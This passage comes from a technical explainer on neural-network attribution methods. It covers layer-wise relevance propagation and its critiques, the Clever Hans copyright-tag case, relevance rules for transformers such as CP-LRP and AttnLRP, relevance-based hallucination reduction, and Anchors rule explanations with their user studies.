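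The small network suggests why a mixture of rules helps. If the positive-weight rule also applies at the output, h1 receives the entire 5 and the inputs get 5/3 and 10/3, while h2 receives nothing even though it lowers the output. Near the output, such negative connections help separate classes, so a rule that discards them tends to produce similar maps for different classes. Lower layers have far more neurons whose contributions nearly cancel, and a rule that favours positive contributions keeps the resulting noise out of the map.

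Pixels require a different rule because every rule in the table multiplies by the input value. A pixel with the value zero would therefore get no relevance, much as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives none to black pixels. One remedy is the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. Another rule divides it in proportion to the squared weights.

The best settings also vary between networks. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the alpha-beta rule worked well with α = 2 and β = 1 on CaffeNet, an early image network, but was more stable with α = 1 and β = 0 on the deeper GoogleNet. This is likely because the first setting passes on twice a neuron's relevance as positive evidence and once as negative evidence. The total absolute relevance can therefore triple at each layer, and this growth can compound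 over more layers in a deeper network.

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, recommend α = 2 and β = 1 partly because these settings give "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", which concerns the maps' plausibility, not their faithfulness. They also report that LRP did better than a gradient method in a version of the deletion test on ImageNet photographs. They concede that no single rule suits every model and dataset, and researchers are still searching for good settings. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to tune the rules for faithfulness, sensitivity and sparseness, then merges the resulting maps into one.

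LRP is fast to run once someone has chosen the rules. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) states that it needs one forward and one backward pass, and *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites a comparison in which LRP took one to two seconds, LIME 22 and SHAP 108. Programming LRP takes more effort than running it, because each new type of layer, such as the attention layers in transformers, needs its own rule.

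Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, reduce this work by writing rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition, instead of for whole layers. Their program handled 15 architectures without architecture-specific code. On the image network VGG, it scored 1.77 on a measure of faithfulness, compared with 1.69 for a specialised implementation. They call the method model-agnostic because it works on any architecture, but it still needs access to the network's internals. For addition, they suggest splitting relevance among the inputs in proportion to their absolute size. Bach and colleagues used the same split in their example of an explanation that conserves relevance but is unrealistic.

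### Deep Taylor decomposition and its critics

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by intuition. Montavon and colleagues tried to derive them from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line or a flat plane. Suppose that x̃ is a root point, meaning an input at which the function is zero. Near x̃, the value f(x) is approximately

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

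with the gradient taken at x̃, and each term of the sum can serve as one input's relevance. For a whole network, a suitable root point is hard to find, and the nearest one may look identical to the original image. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore makes a separate expansion for every neuron.

The relevance of the neuron h2 = ReLU(3x1 − x2) at (1, 2) can be treated as its activation times a constant. One way to reach a root is to shrink the inputs that have positive weights, which is the positive-weight rule. Here only x1 changes, so the root is (2/3, 2) and x1 receives all the relevance. The nearest root in Euclidean distance is (0.7, 2.1), which gives 0.9 of the relevance to x1 and 0.1 to x2, in proportion to the squared weights. Montavon and colleagues choose between such roots according to which inputs are possible. For instance, ReLU activations cannot be negative, so the search for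 a root should not make them negative. On the two-switch model, shrinking x1 and x2 together leads to the root (1/2, 1/2, 1) and the attributions 1/2, 1/2, 0.

For a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases, Montavon and colleagues prove that the derived rules conserve relevance and never produce a negative score. For deeper networks, they must assume that the factor linking a neuron's relevance to its activation is roughly constant. Their derivation also prescribes the positive-weight rule in every layer except the first, so it does not justify the mixtures of rules that practitioners now prefer.

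Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory gives much less support than its users have claimed. They prove that if the root points stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, the decomposition reduces to a form of gradient times input. If the root points can move with the input, the theory can justify any explanation, because each expansion differentiates the relevance from the layer above, and that relevance depends on how the root moves, which the user can choose freely. Unlike Shapley values, the decomposition has no uniqueness theorem to settle the choice.

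Sixt and Landgraf also show that a valid root must lie in the same linear region as the input, where the network's gradient is constant. Deep networks can have enormous numbers of tiny linear regions, and the standard method does not check that the root is in the input's region. On a small test network, they found that the root was outside that region for a substantial number of inputs.

They connect these flaws to an earlier result by Sixt and colleagues about rules that use only positive weights. Passing relevance down through many such layers means multiplying by one all-positive matrix after another. The product soon gives nearly the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top, so the map barely changes when the user selects another class. Weight-randomisation tests detect the same fault. These objections undermine the claim that theory guarantees LRP's explanations. A particular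 map can still be right, and users can check it by changing the input and seeing how the model responds.

### The horse detector and the copyright tag

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) used LRP to compare a neural network with a Fisher-vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs labelled with twenty kinds of object. The Fisher-vector classifier, which is not a neural network, describes small patches of the image by their brightness gradients and compares them with typical patterns learned from the training images. A separate linear classifier for each kind of object then uses statistics of the differences to decide whether the image contains that object. To explain a decision by the Fisher-vector classifier, the researchers passed relevance back to the patches with the epsilon rule and spread each patch's relevance evenly over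 its pixels.

The two models did almost equally well on horses. The Fisher-vector model had an average precision of 80.45% and the network had 81.60%. Average precision measures how well a model ranks images with the object above images without it. Over all twenty kinds of object, the gap was much wider, with 59.99% for the Fisher-vector model and 72.12% for the network.

In the heat maps for one horse photograph, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher-vector model's relevance lay in the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. That model's average heat map over many horse photographs also showed high relevance in the same corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) that about 20% of the horse images had such a tag at the bottom or bottom left, which nobody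 had noticed when the benchmark was set up.

A heat map alone would have been weak evidence. The 2016 paper had tested its Fisher-vector maps with a version of the deletion test, but compared them only with a random order, which is easy to beat. Editing the photographs was a much stronger test. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's prediction and heat map hardly changed. They also added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the horse detector had correctly rejected, and the detector then classified the car as a horse. This second edit is particularly convincing because removing part of an image can lower a score just by damaging the picture, but damage alone would not be expected to make the detector classify a car as a horse.

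The 2019 paper calls such behaviour a "Clever Hans" strategy. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was relying on his questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

The edits show how the tag affected the detector's output in particular pictures, but not how many of its correct answers depended on the tag. About four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the detector must also have used other cues. Many of the untagged photographs came from riding competitions, and the heat maps showed that the hurdles were among these cues.

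A summary statistic would probably have missed the tag, which people found by looking at where the relevance was. The 2016 paper also reports the ratio of average relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box to the average inside it. A high ratio indicates reliance on the surroundings. For boats, the ratio was 1.08 for the Fisher-vector model and 0.28 for the network, because the Fisher-vector model was mostly detecting water. For horses, the Fisher-vector model's ratio was only 0.40, lower than its ratios for chairs and sofas.

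The comparison does not establish that neural networks are less prone to such shortcuts. The network was trained first on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, and then on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher-vector model was trained only on the 2007 training images. The 2019 paper attributes part of the difference to this training, and notes that the Fisher-vector model represents different areas of the image separately, which makes it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same place. The heat maps also came from different rules, with the alpha-beta rule used for the network, but this does not affect the results of the edits.

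The 2019 paper introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which shrinks heat maps to a common size and groups similar ones so that researchers don't have to inspect thousands by hand. For the Fisher-vector model's horse detector, it found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, and the tag in upright and in wide photographs. It also revealed a shortcut in the network's aeroplane detector, where one group of maps showed relevance along the borders of the image. The network accepted only square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their edge pixels, which usually produced a plain blue strip in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had not noticed the problem when they inspected heat maps for all twenty kinds of object by hand.

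## Relevance propagation in transformers and language models

Most language models are transformers, which contain operations that the propagation rules for image classifiers handle badly. The two main sets of replacement rules are CP-LRP (2022), which treats attention weights as constants, and AttnLRP (2024), which passes relevance through them. AttnLRP did better in its developers' tests, but later comparisons have had mixed results.

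### Why attention breaks the older rules

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, and each comparison produces a number called an attention logit. The softmax function turns these logits into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values:

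A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV.

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, A holds the attention weights, and d is the length of a query.

Suppose two tokens have attention logits of ln 3 (about 1.10) and 0. Softmax exponentiates these to 3 and 1, then divides by their sum to give weights of 3/4 and 1/4. If the tokens' values are the single numbers 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5. We assume the output's relevance is also 5.

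In an ordinary layer, each input is multiplied by a fixed weight, so the input can take all the relevance. In AV, both factors depend on the input. Suppose we apply the epsilon rule twice, once with the attention weights held fixed and once with the values held fixed. The values then receive 3 and 2, and so do the attention weights, for a total of 10 instead of 5. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove that this doubling always occurs, apart from the tiny amount that ε absorbs.

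Softmax causes a different problem. It outputs weights of 1/N even when all N logits are zero, so a rule that enforces conservation has to give relevance to inputs whose value is zero. The next propagation step divides by that value, and the relevance explodes. Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on LLaMa 2-7b and got relevances as large as 10¹⁵, which made the heat maps look like random noise. With CP-LRP and AttnLRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

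Transformers also normalise the numbers representing each token, usually by dividing them by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers then has almost no effect on the normalised output, so gradient times input adds up to almost zero. With a variance of 1 and the usual stabilising constant of 10⁻⁶, the sum is only about a millionth of that output. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identify attention and normalisation as the main reasons why gradients do not reliably show what each input contributed to a transformer's prediction.

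### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

CP-LRP, the method of Ali and colleagues, computes the attention weights and the standard deviations for the input, then treats them as constants in the backward pass. In code, this means "detaching" them. The attention layer is then linear in the values, which receive relevances of 3 and 2 in the example, and conservation holds. The queries and keys receive no relevance, so the explanation covers what each token passed on but not why the model attended to it.

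AttnLRP divides the relevance of a matrix product between both factors:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε).

Here Aⱼᵢ is the weight that token j gives to token i, p runs over the numbers in a value, and Rⱼₚ is the relevance of the output Oⱼₚ. The formula for the values is the same, except that it sums over j. Each product of a weight and a value gets relevance in proportion to its size, with half going to the weight and half to the value. In the example, the attention weights receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the values. Achtibat and colleagues note that the equal split is also the Shapley value of a product with a baseline of zero. SHAP divides the output of the two-switch model in half for the same reason.

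The attention weights then pass their relevance back through the softmax:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ),

where xᵢ is a logit, sᵢ is the resulting weight and Rᵢ is that weight's relevance. The first logit receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.41, and the second receives 0 because it is 0. The negative sign makes sense. More attention to the first token would take weight away from the second, whose value is larger, and so lower the output. CP-LRP cannot express this.

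However, the total relevance changes from 2.5 at the attention weights to −0.41 at the logits. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a bias term, arguing that softmax produces non-zero weights even when its inputs are zero. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the softmax rule is gradient times input and does not conserve relevance between the layer's inputs and outputs.

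For normalisation, AttnLRP passes each number's relevance through unchanged:

R(xᵢ) = R(yᵢ), where yᵢ = xᵢ / g(x)

and g(x) is the standard deviation or a similar measure of size. This has the same effect as CP-LRP's constant. Achtibat and colleagues derive all three rules from deep Taylor decomposition, but with different reference points: the actual input for softmax and zero for normalisation. This is the freedom that Sixt and Landgraf criticised, so the derivation gives little reason to trust the rules, and the case for them has to come from tests.

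Like earlier versions of LRP, AttnLRP needs only about one backward pass, but it uses more memory than methods that remove tokens. On a machine with four 40 GB GPUs, token-removal methods could explain a 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 with a full context of 4,096 tokens, but LRP ran out of memory.

### AttnLRP's tests and the ice bear

Achtibat and colleagues ran the deletion test in both directions, most relevant tokens first and least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves. For LLaMa 2-7b predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored highest at 10.93, followed by a gradient-weighted version of attention rollout at 9.79. CP-LRP scored 7.85 and Integrated Gradients 4.05. Integrated Gradients used only 20 steps, the low end of the range its inventors recommend, so it might have done better with more.

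The gap was larger for Mixtral 8x7b, whose router chooses which parts of the network process each token. The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly from a passage and checked whether the most relevant token lay inside the annotated answer. It did in 96% of cases for AttnLRP and 50% for CP-LRP. When the question was which country Normandy is in, AttnLRP gave the highest relevance to "France" and CP-LRP to "Normandy". The test measures plausibility and counts only "France" as correct, although a model presumably needs both words to find the answer.

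More than half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP on Mixtral came from its rules for gated layers and the router. Replacing CP-LRP's attention rules with AttnLRP's raised the accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70. Adding the new rules for gated layers, which multiply two computed quantities, raised it to 0.78, and adding those for the router raised it to 0.96. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gates or routers in the original CP-LRP, so Achtibat and colleagues extended it by treating these parts as constants too.

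On a vision transformer, how the method handled attention made even less difference. AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the original CP-LRP scored 2.53, but CP-LRP scored 6.06 when it used the gamma rule, as AttnLRP did.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to the neurons inside a model. Achtibat and colleagues gave the small language model Phi-1.5 a prompt about where ice bears live, which it completed with "Arctic". Neuron 3948 in layer 17 was among the most relevant. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most strongly were about cold, and its outgoing weights favoured words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". When the researchers switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another that they had linked to sweets, the model's answer became the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness changed the answer to "desert".

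These interventions are better evidence than a heat map because they show that the neurons can change the output. But both new answers involved amplifying a different neuron, which may be enough by itself to override "Arctic", so the interventions do not show how much the original answer depended on neuron 3948. A stricter test would switch off only neuron 3948 and compare the result with switching off other neurons at random. Studies that use relevance to find whole circuits of neurons include tests closer to this.

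### The three-factor product

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that under AttnLRP's product rule, an input's relevance depends on the order of multiplication. The paper's example is y = x1x2x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output and its relevance are both 24. A network can compute this as (x1x2)x3 or as x1(x2x3). Each multiplication splits its relevance equally between its two factors, so x1 receives 6 in the first case and 12 in the second.

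| Calculation | First split | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1x2)x3 | 12 to x1x2, 12 to x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x1(x2x3) | 12 to x1, 12 to x2x3 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The two networks compute the same function, so the rule violates implementation invariance. The leave-one-out score is 24 for every factor in both networks, since setting any factor to zero makes the product zero. If the network multiplies all three factors in one operation, the scores under AttnLRP's rule for a product of several factors are a third set, 8 for each factor, which are also the Shapley values with an all-zero baseline.

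The softmax rule has a similar weakness. Adding 1 to both logits in the earlier example changes the relevances from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38, even though the attention weights and the output stay the same.

You and colleagues also tested the product rule on a small trained network. They removed the softmax from an attention layer, which makes (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) equal, and built one version of the network for each order, using the same weights. Both versions classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, whereas implementation invariance requires a correlation of 1, and their correlation with leave-one-out scores was close to zero. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, so implementation invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

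In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping, so the objection doesn't show that AttnLRP's scores for LLaMa are wrong. The regrouping example still shows that a factor's share can reflect the order of the arithmetic, so it is risky to read a score of 12 as twice the importance of a score of 6.

### Why the tests disagree

You et al. then compared the methods on BERT-base, an older and smaller language model, by how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out scores. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, which contains longer reviews, the two methods' correlations were almost the same. Skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and later layers. They attribute this partly to the softmax rule's reliance on the gradient, which describes the effect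 of small changes to the logits, whereas removing a token is a large change.

Arras and colleagues judged explanations by grammar instead. They collected 29,000 examples of natural text in which a language model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, and explained the difference between the model's scores for the two forms. An explanation passed if one of its two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama 3 but worse on GPT-2. The best method on GPT-2 was ALTI-Logit, which, like CP-LRP, treats attention weights as constants and does not trace contributions back through the feed-forward layers. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differed.

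Higher is better in every row of the table. The removal test is the area between the two curves.

| Test | Model | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, Wikipedia | LLaMa 2-7b | 10.93 | 7.85 | Achtibat and colleagues |
| Removal, SST | BERT-base | 0.83 | 0.79 | You and colleagues |
| Removal, IMDB | BERT-base | 6.36 | 6.75 | You and colleagues |
| Leave-one-out, SST | BERT-base | 0.22 | 0.52 | You and colleagues |
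| Leave-one-out, IMDB | BERT-base | 0.25 | 0.26 | You and colleagues |
| Subject in top two | BERT-base | 0.775 | 0.688 | Arras and colleagues |
| Subject in top two | GPT-2 small | 0.705 | 0.738 | Arras and colleagues |
| Subject in top two | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.884 | 0.690 | Arras and colleagues |

The disagreement arises partly because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a single token, while the removal test removes many. Leave-one-out scores did worse than both LRP methods in the removal test, with 0.78 on SST and only 3.14 on IMDB, so a method that reproduced them perfectly would also do worse. The either-switch model shows how this can happen. Its leave-one-out scores are all zero, so they don't show which switch to remove first, while scores of 1/2, 1/2, 0 correctly put the ignored switch last. Long reviews probably contain many redundant words, which would explain why leave-one-out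 did so badly on IMDB.

The correlation depends on the sizes of the scores, but the removal test depends only on their order. Achtibat and colleagues removed a token by replacing its numbers with zeros, while You and colleagues blocked the model from attending to it.

Differences between models explain some of the rest. Gated layers, which BERT lacks, account for almost half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP on LLaMa 2. Model differences cannot explain everything, because even on BERT-base alone, CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out while AttnLRP agrees better with grammar.

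Neither standard shows which method is more faithful. The grammar test assumes that a model that picks the right verb form used the subject to do so, but the model may have relied on another word. Leave-one-out scores measure real effects on the model, but users can compute them directly for short texts, so CP-LRP's ability to approximate them is a weak reason to prefer it. AttnLRP has the better record on recent language models and, unlike CP-LRP, assigns relevance to queries and keys. For a particular model, both methods are still worth checking by removing the tokens they rank highest.

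### Positions and easier implementations

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need a separate signal for each token's position. Some add a position vector to the token's own vector at the input. Others, including the Llama models, rotate the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods leave out the relevance of this signal. Its method, PA-LRP, treats the input as pairs of tokens and positions. If the model adds the two vectors, PA-LRP divides the relevance between them in proportion to their values. If the model rotates queries and keys, PA-LRP assigns half of their relevance to the rotation. It then adds each position's relevance to that of its token.

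The improvement over AttnLRP was mostly small. When LLaMa 3-8B answered multiple-choice questions, PA-LRP raised the score on one perturbation test from 0.365 to 0.377, and for next-word prediction the score rose from 0.559 to 0.562. The relevance of positions alone scored 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, which also beat AttnLRP. On a smaller model, Tiny-LLaMa, Bakish and colleagues report that the position-only variant reduced error by 51%, while the full method reduced it by 39%. PA-LRP also discards negative relevance from its final scores, so they no longer add up to the output and cannot show evidence against a prediction.

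Arras and colleagues made AttnLRP easier to run by changing a few operations so that ordinary gradient times input returns its relevances. For a product ab, the program computes half of ab normally and adds a detached copy of the other half. The output stays the same but the gradient halves, so each factor receives half of the relevance. This implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

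DynamicLRP, the program by Lee and Millan Arias with rules for 47 elementary operations, follows the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients. This record omits some numbers that LRP needs, such as the two terms of an addition, because the gradient of a sum does not depend on them. DynamicLRP postpones each step that needs missing numbers until it has recovered them from elsewhere in the record.

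DynamicLRP's rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including Mamba, a language model without attention. Coverage means that the program can calculate relevances, but these may not be faithful. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness only on models with fewer than a billion parameters. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's score of 1.46 and ran about 60% faster, but in this test it skipped the softmax when propagating relevance, as CP-LRP does.

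### Using relevance against hallucination

In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) use relevance to change a model's answers as well as explain them. They study models that answer questions about images or sound and sometimes describe things that are not there. Using AttnLRP, they found that text tokens received most of the relevance, and that this imbalance tended to be worst when the model was wrong.

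Allouche and Keshet's method, LIME, intervenes before the model produces each token. It makes small changes to the keys and values to raise the relevance of the image or audio tokens, with a penalty for moving far from the model's original predictions. It discards the changes after each token and never alters the model's weights. The method is unrelated to the LIME of Ribeiro and colleagues.

On yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, the method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best rival method that also needed no training reached 87.0%. When the same model described photographs, the share of sentences that mentioned a non-existent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. Recall, the share of objects in the photographs that the descriptions mentioned, also fell from 75.2% to 72%, so some of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects.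 On two other models, recall rose while hallucinations fell.

The image's share of the relevance rose from 0.10 to 0.17, but this is weak evidence of better grounding because the method optimises relevance directly. Relevance also became more concentrated on the object in question, which is more informative because the method was not given the object's location. In a sample of 100 photographs, the fraction of image relevance inside the object's bounding box rose from 0.27 to 0.35. The method is slow because it runs several optimisation steps for every token and differentiates through the relevance calculation.

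## Anchors, if-then rules for single predictions

Every method so far produces scores, which do not show what other inputs they apply to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates the problem with a neural network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. The network labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME's scores for that sentence suggest that "not" contributes to the positive label. A reader who applied this to a sentence containing "not good" would be wrong, because the network labels that sentence negative.

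Their alternative is a rule, such as "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the prediction is positive." They call such a rule an anchor because it holds the prediction in place while the rest of the input changes. The method is model-agnostic, and using a rule takes no arithmetic. If either word is missing, the rule gives no basis for a prediction.

### Precision, confidence and coverage

A rule A is a list of conditions that the input x satisfies. The perturbation distribution D generates altered copies z. For text, the 2018 paper keeps the words in the rule and replaces some of the others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. Two quantities describe the rule:

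prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ), cov(A) = P( z satisfies A ).

Here f gives the predicted class, not a score. Precision is how often the prediction holds where the rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies. Nobody can compute the precision of a complex model exactly, so the definition of an anchor allows for sampling error:

P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the paper, the precision threshold τ and the confidence level 1 − δ are both 0.95. An anchor can therefore fail on up to 5% of the copies it covers, and its true precision has a small chance of being below the threshold. Among the rules that qualify, the method searches for the one with the greatest coverage. Otherwise the task would be trivial, since a rule that lists every feature of x always qualifies but applies to almost nothing else.

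### The search for a rule

The number of possible rules doubles with every feature, so the search builds a rule one condition at a time. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input. For "This movie is not bad", the first round has five candidates, one for each word. For each candidate, the search generates altered sentences that keep that word, runs the model on them and records how often the prediction stays positive. It then adds another word to the most precise candidate and continues until a rule qualifies.

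Running the model takes most of the computation, and testing every candidate rule equally often would waste runs on poor ones. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use KL-LUCB, a procedure that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013) analysed in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the best ones in few pulls. Here each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull runs the model on one altered copy of the input. The payout is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 otherwise.

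KL-LUCB keeps a lower and an upper bound on the precision of each candidate. In every round, it draws one copy for the candidate with the highest average so far and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε, which the paper sets to 0.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first candidate's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's.

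The bounds come from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They are especially tight for precisions near 1, the range that matters for anchors. Suppose a rule has preserved the prediction in all n copies so far, and ignore the extra margin needed for comparing many rules over many rounds. The KL lower bound at 95% confidence is then 0.05^(1/n), which passes 0.95 after 59 copies. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a forerunner of the method, used Hoeffding bounds instead. The corresponding Hoeffding bound is 1 − √(ln 20 / (2n)), which passes 0.95 after 600 copies.

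Once KL-LUCB has chosen a leading rule, the search compares that rule's bounds with τ. If τ lies between them, the search draws more copies until either the lower bound rises above τ, which makes the rule an anchor, or the upper bound falls below τ.

This greedy version cannot undo a bad early choice, and it looks for a short rule without measuring coverage. The full method uses beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates at each length and extends them all. It returns the qualifying rule with the greatest coverage. Adding a condition never increases coverage, so the search can drop any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found.

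### Why the guarantee depends on the samples

This example uses the two-switch model, where each switch is equally likely to be on or off. The model predicts "yes" for the input (1, 1, 1).

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 0.25 | 1 |
| x1 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x3 = 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| all three switches on | 1 | 0.125 |

In the first round x1 and x2 tie, and the tolerance lets the search pick either. The second round adds the other, and the resulting rule correctly explains the prediction. For the either-switch model, x1 = 1 alone has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. Anchors therefore distinguish the two models, unlike SHAP and Integrated Gradients. However, x2 = 1 is an equally good anchor for the either-switch model. The search returns only one of them, so a reader may wrongly infer that the other switch has no influence.

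Suppose x2 is on in 96% of the samples in which x1 is on. In the two-switch model, the rule x1 = 1 has a precision of 0.96, so it passes the 0.95 threshold, and it covers more samples than the rule with both conditions. The anchor therefore leaves out x2, even though the model never outputs "yes" unless x2 is on. The precision guarantee depends on the sampling distribution as well as the model.

A rule's measured precision also depends on how the software draws samples. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values that the rule fixes and copy the rest of the row from a real record. This does not preserve the correlation between the two switches, so the sampled precision can differ from the precision among real records that satisfy the rule. If x2 is on in half of all records, the rule x1 = 1 gets a sampled precision of only 0.5, even if 96% of the real records with x1 on also have x2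 on. The search then adds x2 to the rule.

### Tests with simulated users and students

Some anchors reveal faults in a model. In a system that answers questions about photographs, the word "What" alone was an anchor for the answer "dog", and the system gave that answer even when asked what floor the picture showed. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, one anchor for "rearrested" included the conditions male, black and unmarried. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

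"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" first uses simulated users to test whether anchors help someone predict a model's behaviour. It trains a logistic regression, 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each of three tabular datasets, which cover income, rearrest and loans. The simulated user read an explanation of one prediction and applied it to unseen cases. With anchors, the user's predictions were right 93.4% to 99.7% of the time. A user who applied LIME's scores to every case was right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time.

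A more careful user would apply LIME only where its linear model gives a confident answer. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated this by tuning a confidence cut-off on the test data until LIME matched the precision of anchors, which no real user could do. With this cut-off, neither method had consistently better coverage. LIME covered about twice as many cases on the income data, while anchors covered two to three times as many on the loan data. A single anchor often covered few cases, as few as 1.1% for the network trained on the rearrest data. For the boosted trees on the same data, ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half of the cases.

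The 26 participants in the user study were all students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. On the income and rearrest data, each participant looked through ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, then a second. Before the explanations and after each one, they predicted the model's output for ten new cases. Each participant used LIME on one dataset and anchors on the other. A similar test used questions about two photographs, with 20 questions before and 20 after the explanations. Participants could answer "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to predict only when very confident.

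In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of predictions that were right, and the second is the percentage of cases for which participants made a prediction.

| Explanations seen | Income | Rearrest | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 / 79.6 | 83.1 / 63.5 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 68.4 / 30.8 |
| One from LIME | 68.3 / 89.2 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 76.3 / 54.2 |
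| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 | 97.8 / 24.6 | 93.0 / 31.9 | 98.9 / 27.3 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 / 78.5 | 72.9 / 63.1 | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4 / 62.3 | 95.8 / 45.4 | – | – |

Participants with one anchor were almost always right, but they made far fewer predictions. Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough share of all cases that they predicted correctly. After one explanation of the income model, this share is 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors. It is also higher with LIME in every other comparison in the table. But anchors helped participants avoid mistakes. On the income data, participants were wrong on about 28% of all cases after one LIME explanation and on none after one anchor. Anchors are therefore the better choice when a confident mistake is worse than making no prediction.

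After seeing one explanation, participants also took a third to two thirds as long per prediction with anchors as with LIME, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors. People without technical training might respond differently.

### What the search finds in text

The software may not implement the method that the 2018 paper describes. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) examine its default setting for text, which replaces words with the meaningless token "UNK" instead of similar words. They prove that this amounts to replacing each word outside the rule independently with probability 0.5. For a classifier that answers "positive" only if "not" and "bad" are both present, the sentence "This movie is not bad" therefore behaves like the two-switch model with independent switches. The rule "not" has a precision of 0.5, and adding "bad" raises it to 1.

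Their other proofs concern an idealised version that checks every possible rule and returns the shortest one that qualifies, breaking ties by choosing the most precise. They assume a classifier that represents a text by how often each word occurs in it, multiplied by a weight that is larger for words found in few documents. Under these conditions, a word that the classifier ignores never appears in the anchor. This does not fully hold for the actual software, which estimates precision from a finite number of samples.

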